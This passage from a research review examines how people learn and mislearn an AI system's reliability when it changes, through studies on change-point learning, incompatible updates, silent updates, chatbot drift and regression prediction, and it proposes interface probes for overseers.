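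Confidently wrong answers to one kind of question also reduced people's trust in the AI on another kind. When the wrong answers were all about maths or all about trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. Sessions lasted about seven minutes on average, so the experiment can't show whether the distrust would last until the next day or persist through a month of good work by the AI.

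### Learning that something has changed

In the Bayesian benchmark, the AI's accuracy never changes, so old and new results count equally. Equal weighting is the wrong way to learn about an AI that changes, for example through a software update. Suppose an agent is right in 90 of its first 100 reports, then its accuracy falls to 50% and it is right in 10 of the next 20. A developer who counts all 120 reports equally estimates its accuracy at 83%, while one who realises that the agent has changed and counts only the new reports estimates 50%. But if a developer discards the old record after every failure, their estimate will fluctuate even when the agent is stable.

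A learner that updates at a fixed rate also has difficulty at a change point, a moment when past experience stops being a good guide. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* gives the example of a share whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. The learner predicts the price accurately before the jump but poorly just after it.

Nassar and colleagues proposed in 2010 that people vary their update rate to deal with change points. *Neural encoding of task-dependent errors during adaptive learning* gives a rule of this kind:

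*α* = *Ω* + (1 − *Ω*) · *τ*

The update rate *α* is the fraction of the latest error that the person corrects. *Ω* is the probability that a change has just occurred, and *τ* is how uncertain the person already was about the current average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose someone expects a stock to cost $10 and *τ* is 0.1. A price of $11 could easily be chance, so *Ω* might be 0.05. The rate is then 0.145, and the estimate rises by 14.5 cents. A price of $20 is hard to explain without a change. If *Ω* is 0.9, the rate is 0.91 and the estimate rises to $19.10.

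People also update faster after a change when they estimate probabilities, which is closer to judging an AI's accuracy. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* found this in 96 people, whose probability estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the best possible ones, compared with 0.96 when they tracked sizes. Probabilities are harder to estimate because a success or failure carries less information than a number such as a price.

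How strongly a failure suggests a change also depends on what the person expected. In the table, the developer initially sees a 1% chance that the agent's accuracy has just changed and assumes that, if it has, any new accuracy is equally likely.

| Failures in a row | Probability of a change, if the agent had seemed 95% reliable | Probability of a change, if it had seemed 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|
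| 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

Three failures in a row are almost conclusive evidence of a problem to someone who thought the agent was nearly perfect, but unremarkable to someone who expected three in ten of its reports to be false. A sudden loss of trust can therefore be reasonable given the person's earlier beliefs. If the developer's 95% estimate was wrong all along, they may conclude that the agent has got worse when they are seeing its usual failures for the first time.

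### When people react too much or too little

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) reports three experiments on when people misjudge whether something has changed. Massey and Wu proposed that people respond mainly to the signal in front of them and give too little weight to how often the system that produced it changes and how clear that system's signals are. They call this system neglect.

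An extreme example with invented numbers shows the effect. One developer uses an agent that rarely changes, with a 2% chance of a recent change, and sees a vague sign of trouble that is 1.5 times as likely if the agent has changed. The developer's estimate that it has changed should rise to only 3%. Another developer uses an agent that changes often, with a 30% chance of a recent change, and sees a clear sign that is nine times as likely if the agent has changed. That estimate should rise to 79%. If both developers ignore these differences and estimate 25%, the first has over-reacted and the second has under-reacted.

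In the experiments, people under-reacted most in unstable environments with precise signals and over-reacted most in stable environments with noisy ones. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* later found that system neglect also described the probability judgements of 30 people well.

The participants in these experiments weren't judging an AI, but an interface could supply the information that people tend to neglect. It could show, next to a failed test, how often the agent's behaviour has changed in the past year and how often that test fails when the behaviour hasn't changed. Developers would then have a reason to take a clear failure more seriously if their agent changes often, and to wait for a second sign if it is stable.

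### Slow on average, but sudden after errors

People in Biswas and colleagues' experiment revised their beliefs only half as much as they should have, yet a few confident mistakes were enough to lower bets for the rest of a session. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In most versions, the adviser's reliability changed without warning, in one case from 90% to 30% and back.

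Of the eight models the researchers compared, the best overall had two learners running in parallel. One corrected about 1% to 4% of each error, depending on the version of the experiment, and the other corrected 11% to 44%. People normally gave the slow learner's estimate. If the two estimates differed too much, which suggests something has changed, people gave the fast learner's estimate instead. In the fast and slow model of reaching, by contrast, the two outputs are always added together.

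The next table shows a person who starts at 80%, updates at rates of 2% and 35%, and switches to the fast estimate when the gap exceeds 30 points. These settings are close to typical values from the study.

| Result | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | What the person says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Failure | 78% | 52% | 78% |
| Failure | 77% | 34% | 34% |
| Success | 77% | 57% | 77% |
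| Success | 78% | 72% | 78% |

The first failure hardly changes the stated estimate, but the second cuts it by more than half. A person like this could look slow to learn when their revisions are averaged over many results, yet still lose confidence abruptly after a run of errors.

People also differed in ways the average does not show. Among the students whose answers clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fitted best for 7% to 47%, depending on the version of the experiment. The model that assumed a fixed reliability and counted every result equally fitted best for at most 9%. An average of half the Bayesian rate could therefore come from a mixture of people who hardly update, people who update gradually and people who update suddenly.

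The two-speed model doesn't explain why one success is enough to restore the person's estimate in the table, while bets in the experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues stayed low through 45 normal questions. Those participants may have recovered their estimate of the AI's accuracy but lost confidence in their ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The two studies also used different measures, since participants estimated a probability in one and placed bets in the other.

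Decisions can also change sharply when beliefs change only slightly. A developer who reruns the tests whenever they think the AI's reports are less than 80% reliable will go from never rerunning them to always rerunning them if a single failure lowers their estimate from 82% to 78%. A monitor based only on the reruns might wrongly indicate that the developer's trust had collapsed.

Distrust may last longer outside the laboratory, because people who distrust an AI use it less and so see less of the evidence that could change their minds. Participants in the betting experiment saw whether the AI was right no matter how they bet. But a developer who stops giving an agent database work after two bad failures won't see it succeed at that work, even if the fault has gone. An interface could provide the missing evidence by running the agent on old database jobs with known answers and showing the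 developer the results.

The timing of a forecast question also affects the answer. An interface that prompted the person in the table for an estimate right after the second failure would record 34%, but one success later it would record 77%. It would need to repeat the question after several more results to distinguish a passing reaction from a lasting change of mind.

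## What happens to users' models when the AI is updated

An update can make an AI more accurate but its overseer's model of it less accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then its developer releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes new mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make the wrong decision for some of them. Drivers can face the same problem when a manufacturer updates a car's software remotely.

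### A better AI and a worse team

Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game. Players labelled objects as defective or not, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's label or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing.

The correct labels were random, so players couldn't get better at the task itself. They could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, such as every object that was both blue and square. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average.

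The game lasted 150 rounds, and at the 75th the accuracy of Marvin, the AI, rose from 80% to 85%. For some players the update was compatible, meaning that it introduced no new mistakes. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others the update was incompatible, and Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. The compatible update improved players' results. Players who got the incompatible update did worse than those whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its failures again.

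The new failures depended on three features instead of two, and people find longer rules harder to learn. This could explain part of the gap between players with the incompatible update and players with no update. Players with the compatible update also faced a three-feature rule, but they lost nothing if they missed the third feature.

A hypothetical set of 100 objects shows how a player can lose money after an incompatible update. Suppose the player knows exactly when the old Marvin failed and keeps playing the same way after the update.

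| Old Marvin | New Marvin | Objects | Player's choice | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | Accept | $2.80 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Accept | −$1.60 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | Compute | $0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Compute | $0 |

The player used to earn $3.20 on 100 objects and now earns $1.20, although Marvin is right 85 times instead of 80. The ten objects in the second row account for the whole drop. The player also misses out on 60 cents in the third row by computing answers that Marvin would now get right.

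Once the player has learned the new pattern, they can earn $3.40, 20 cents more than before the update. At that rate, they must play 1,000 objects to make up for every 100 they played with an outdated model of the AI. If updates arrive more often than that, a series of improvements could leave the player worse off.

### Counting new errors and training against them

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

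*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

In the table, *C* is 70/80, or 87.5%. An update with no new errors scores 100%.

Ordinary training often produces much lower compatibility scores. The researchers trained two kinds of program, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would fail to repay, or a patient would die in hospital. All improved with more data, but their compatibility scores were between 40% and 76%. At worst, the better program was wrong on 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right.

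The proposed remedy changes what the program tries to minimise during training:

*L*_c = *L* + *λ* · *D*

*L* is the usual penalty for mistakes. *D* is the same penalty applied only to cases the old version got right, and *λ* is the weight on *D*. If *λ* is 1, a new mistake counts twice as much as a mistake the old version also made. In tests on the three prediction tasks, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

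A new error harms some users more than others. The score *C* does not account for what users believe, but Bansal and colleagues also define a local form of compatibility, which covers only the cases where a particular user trusts the AI. A developer who reruns every database test will probably find a new fault in the agent's database code, but the same fault in code the developer never checks could go unnoticed for weeks. Measuring local compatibility, however, requires knowing what the developer trusts the agent to do.

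Companies could also explain each update to users. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is always practical, because updates may be frequent and the changes are often impossible to summarise in a way people can understand.

### Noticing that accuracy has changed

People can notice a change in accuracy if they can see the AI's mistakes. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people a system that seemed to find human faces in photographs. Participants reviewed three rounds of 30 images. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 80% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Each participant saw 18 errors in total.

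Afterwards, participants rated how much the system had changed. Compared with those who saw constant accuracy, participants who saw accuracy improve gave ratings 1.37 standard deviations more positive, while those who saw it decline gave ratings only 0.50 standard deviations more negative. A decline was therefore harder to notice than an improvement of the same size.

Whether the system improved or worsened had no detectable effect on trust at the end of the session, even though it had just made nine errors in 30 images for one group and three for another. Participants may have been judging the whole session, in which everyone saw the same number of errors. This is another reason for an interface to ask users about the AI's next jobs rather than their trust in it.

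About half of the participants corrected the system's errors and believed that it learned from their corrections. Whether or not the system improved, these participants trusted it less and thought it was less accurate than did people who only marked its answers as right or wrong. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that making corrections led people to remember the errors better. If so, a developer who corrects an agent's mistakes by hand may be slow to recognize that a new version is better.

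Anyone can tell whether a box surrounds a face, but a developer who never reruns the tests would be much less likely to notice a change.

### Changing instructions to suit a new model

Users also have to learn what to ask of a new version. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters for image generators, which make pictures from written prompts. In their experiment, 1,893 people tried to recreate a target image in at least ten attempts. Each person used either DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which.

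People using DALL-E 3 produced images closer to the target, by 0.0164 on a measure of similarity, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and this difference grew over the ten attempts.

To find out how much of the gain came from the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. Let *Q*(model, prompts) be the average similarity for a given combination. The total gain then has two parts:

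Gain from the model = *Q*(new, old prompts) − *Q*(old, old prompts)

Gain from the prompts = *Q*(new, new prompts) − *Q*(new, old prompts)

The better model accounted for 0.0084 of the gain, or 51%, and the better prompts accounted for the rest. Running the DALL-E 3 users' prompts through DALL-E 2 did not significantly improve results over the prompts people had written for DALL-E 2. The longer prompts helped only when the model could use the extra detail.

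A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them. The rewriting cut the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58%. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, which made it harder to match a particular image. Learning was also harder for these users, since the results they saw came partly from words they had not written.

The experiment shows that people given a more capable model can find better ways to use it within about 20 minutes when they see each result beside the target. Someone who kept using prompts suited to the old model would miss about half the gain. No participant switched from one model to the other, so the experiment doesn't measure how long old habits last after an update.

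### What changes in wording reveal

Chat logs show people moving between models in ordinary use. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with ChatGPT models through a free public website. They separated what users asked for from how they phrased it. In "Please write a Python program", for example, the task is writing the program, and "please" is part of the phrasing.

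Users kept bringing new tasks but settled on two to four ways of phrasing them, usually within about five conversations. Words that appeared in a person's first five conversations were much more likely to appear later. Users' habits differed and did not converge on a single best style.

The website at first offered GPT-3.5 and later added GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used both enough to compare. These users phrased their last few conversations with GPT-3.5 very similarly, with differences close to zero on the study's scale. Their first few conversations with GPT-4 mostly differed from those by 0.1 to 0.2, about as much as a typical user's conversations differ when starting out. The researchers interpret this as a return to exploration.

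The logs can't show that the new model caused the change. These people chose to try GPT-4 and may have been in the mood to experiment. The conversations just before and after the switch were also further apart in time than the last few with GPT-3.5, and phrasing might have drifted over that interval anyway. Comparing these people with those who stayed on GPT-3.5 over the same period would help separate these explanations.

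Even if the new model did cause the change, a user's new wording doesn't show what they expect of the model. Someone may write a shorter prompt because they think GPT-4 needs less explanation, because a friend recommended it, or because they are curious. People can also change their expectations and keep their wording. Wording is most informative when it reflects a specific expectation about what the model will do. If a developer has always told an agent not to edit the tests and drops the warning after an update, they may think the new version will leave the tests alone without it. An interface could ask them whether that is the reason.

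Public reactions are less direct evidence of where people expect an AI to fail. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 668,063 Reddit posts and found a backlash around the release of GPT-5, followed by a recovery around GPT-5.1. The posts show only how people felt about the releases.

### Silent updates

GPT-4 users on that website had selected the new model themselves, but companies often change an AI without changing its name. In experiments on change points, people learned faster when a surprising result suggested that something had changed. An overseer may see no such result after a silent update.

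Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that a company can change an AI's behaviour without retraining the underlying model. It can change the hidden instructions the model receives, the filters on its output, the tools it can use, or the rules that decide which model handles a request. They scored nine AI companies out of 37 on what they disclose about such changes. The average was 16.4, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

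All nine companies offered version names that developers could use, and eight published a log of changes. But the logs covered new models and prices more reliably than changes in how existing models behaved. Only two companies marked changes relevant to safety. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot used. No company gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system they were using was the one described in its published safety tests.

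An AI can change a lot while its name stays the same. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for a succession of systems in its chat model line, across ten documented releases in 19 months. It published notes on these releases, but a developer who saw only the name in their own software would not have known about them.

The scores measure disclosure, not how often companies make silent updates. One person did the scoring, and a second researcher checked the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to log any change to hidden instructions, filters, tools or routing within a fixed time. An oversight interface could use such a log to time tests of an overseer's expectations, but it would still need a way to identify which changes affect that person's work.

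### Mistral's change in September 2026

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) happened to record a change of this kind from a user's side. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked several chatbots the same two sets of questions twice a day. The chatbots had to score the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions and 15 possible reforms, state their confidence from 1 to 5, and add a short comment.

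The answers from Mistral's chatbot changed on 27 September and stayed different until the study ended. That same day, Mistral renamed the chatbot's private mode "Temporary chat", and the next day the separate "Think" option disappeared. Mistral was moving accounts to a new interface in stages. Its release notes described the move but did not say which model the new version used.

| Mistral's answers | Before 27 September | From 27 September |
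|---|---|---|
| Length of comments on actions, in characters | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| Average size of scores for actions, ignoring sign (maximum 5) | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Confidence about actions (maximum 5) | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Confidence about reforms (maximum 5) | 3.74 | 2.72 |
| Difference between two runs on the same day | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The new system wrote more, made milder judgements, reported less confidence in them and was more consistent from one run to the next. A user who had learned how much weight to give a confidence of 4 would have had to relearn it, and the only visible signs of the change were a renamed mode and a missing option. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the study can't show whether Mistral's judgements got better or worse.

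Some changes were temporary. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores and was less confident than usual. It returned to normal on the day of the release, and Vasilyev found no documented explanation. An overseer who had adjusted to the change would have been wrong about the model again within days.

Vasilyev measured the chatbots but not their users. The study therefore shows that *f*, what the AI does, can change without clear notice, but it provides no evidence on how quickly users' expectations adjust.

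### Regressions that an average conceals

A regression is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, like the ten objects in the second row of Marvin's table. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) counted regressions in a task where language models judge how well a passage answers a search query. They kept the instructions the same, replaced only the model, and compared its judgements with human ones.

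The regression rate was 2.3% for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash and 28.0% for the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. The 28.0% must be a share of all judgements, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct ones, because accuracy fell by about 21 points, from roughly 58% to 37%. On that reading, the update reversed nearly half of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

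An update can also cause regressions even as accuracy rises. Llama 3.1 matched the human judgements far more often than Llama 3 did, but the regression rate was 6.7%. A user who checked only the average would conclude that the update was safe.

The regression rate depended on the instructions as well as the model. When the researchers had the models answer a fixed list of questions about each passage before scoring it, the rate for the move to GPT-5 Mini fell from 28.0% to 11.5%. For many smaller updates, the same method raised the rate. Developers therefore can't use a company's published test results to predict how many regressions to expect with their own instructions and code.

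### Predicting regressions

An interface could warn overseers about likely regressions if a signal in the AI's output predicted them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a signal in six updates to small language models whose inner workings are public. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

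Some signals came from one version alone, such as the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, such as how much the update changed the probability of a given answer. Sheng and Lu then checked whether each signal improved on the new model's confidence.

For multiple-choice questions, confidence was the best signal of a regression, meaning a question that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. In 82% to 85% of comparisons on one large test, a regression looked riskier than a question that had stayed right, where guessing would achieve 50%. But this calculation included only questions that the old model had got right, and in ordinary use nobody would know which those were. Across all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

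Comparisons between the two versions helped more often with programming and harder mathematics. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single signal. The programming results are uncertain because one of the two tests produced only 10 to 17 regressions per update.

The researchers tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In three examples, the better signal caught 29% to 40% of the regressions. Only one example showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because the old model also failed at requests that the new one would have handled correctly. The researchers chose the signals after seeing the results, so a real system would probably do worse. The signals also depend on internal data that companies with closed models do not provide.

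### Using regressions as probes

If an interface has past jobs with known answers, it can run the new version on them to find which results have changed, rather than trying to predict regressions. It could then have the overseer predict the new version's results on some of the changed jobs. This is a proposal, although one experiment has tested part of it.

In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people trained a simulated agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves and received an updated version. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse. One group learned only that the agent had changed. Before deciding which version to keep, the others saw the old and new versions side by side on one of three grids: the one they had just used, a random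 one, or the one where the two versions' scores differed most.

People who saw the grid with the largest difference were significantly better at judging whether the update had improved the agent. Seeing this grid helped most when the agent had become worse, which people otherwise tended to miss because they assumed their feedback had made it better.

The experiment shows that well-chosen contrasts can help people assess an update. Solomon and colleagues did not ask participants to predict the new version's behaviour before seeing it, so the experiment doesn't show whether such predictions would expose an outdated model. The program could also find the most revealing grid because it had the exact point value of each ball and step. A coding agent's work has no such complete scoring rule, so an interface would have to rely on jobs with good tests.

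Suppose the old version of an agent wrote good scheduling code but often broke database code, and the new version does the reverse. The interface could choose some jobs that only the old version got right and some that only the new one gets right. The developer would then estimate the new version's chance of success on each job.

| Estimate for jobs only the old version got right | Estimate for jobs only the new version gets right | What the developer probably expects |
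|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The same strengths and weaknesses as before |
| High | High | An improvement everywhere |
| Low | High | The change that took place |
| Low | Low | Poor work of both kinds |

Both kinds of job are necessary because, with only the first kind, a developer who hasn't noticed the update would look the same as one who has noticed it but expects too much. The first developer needs to know that the agent has changed, and the second needs to know that it now fails at scheduling. The interface should also include jobs with unchanged results, so that developers can't assume every question is about a difference.

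The interface would have to distinguish real changes from chance variation. An agent that succeeds at a job 70% of the time has a 21% chance of succeeding on one run and failing on the next, even without an update (0.7 × 0.3). Repeating each job reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a real change. The same agent would succeed on all five runs in one set and on at most one of the next five only about 0.5% of the time.

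For silent updates, the interface could run a fixed set of jobs every day, much as Vasilyev did with questions, and prompt the developer for predictions when the results shift. It would need to save the old version's results in advance, because the company may withdraw that version. Contracts could also hinder this testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

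After the developer submits the predictions, the interface can show the actual results, which would help correct any mistake. The developer may then remember those jobs, so the next test would need new jobs from the same parts of the project.
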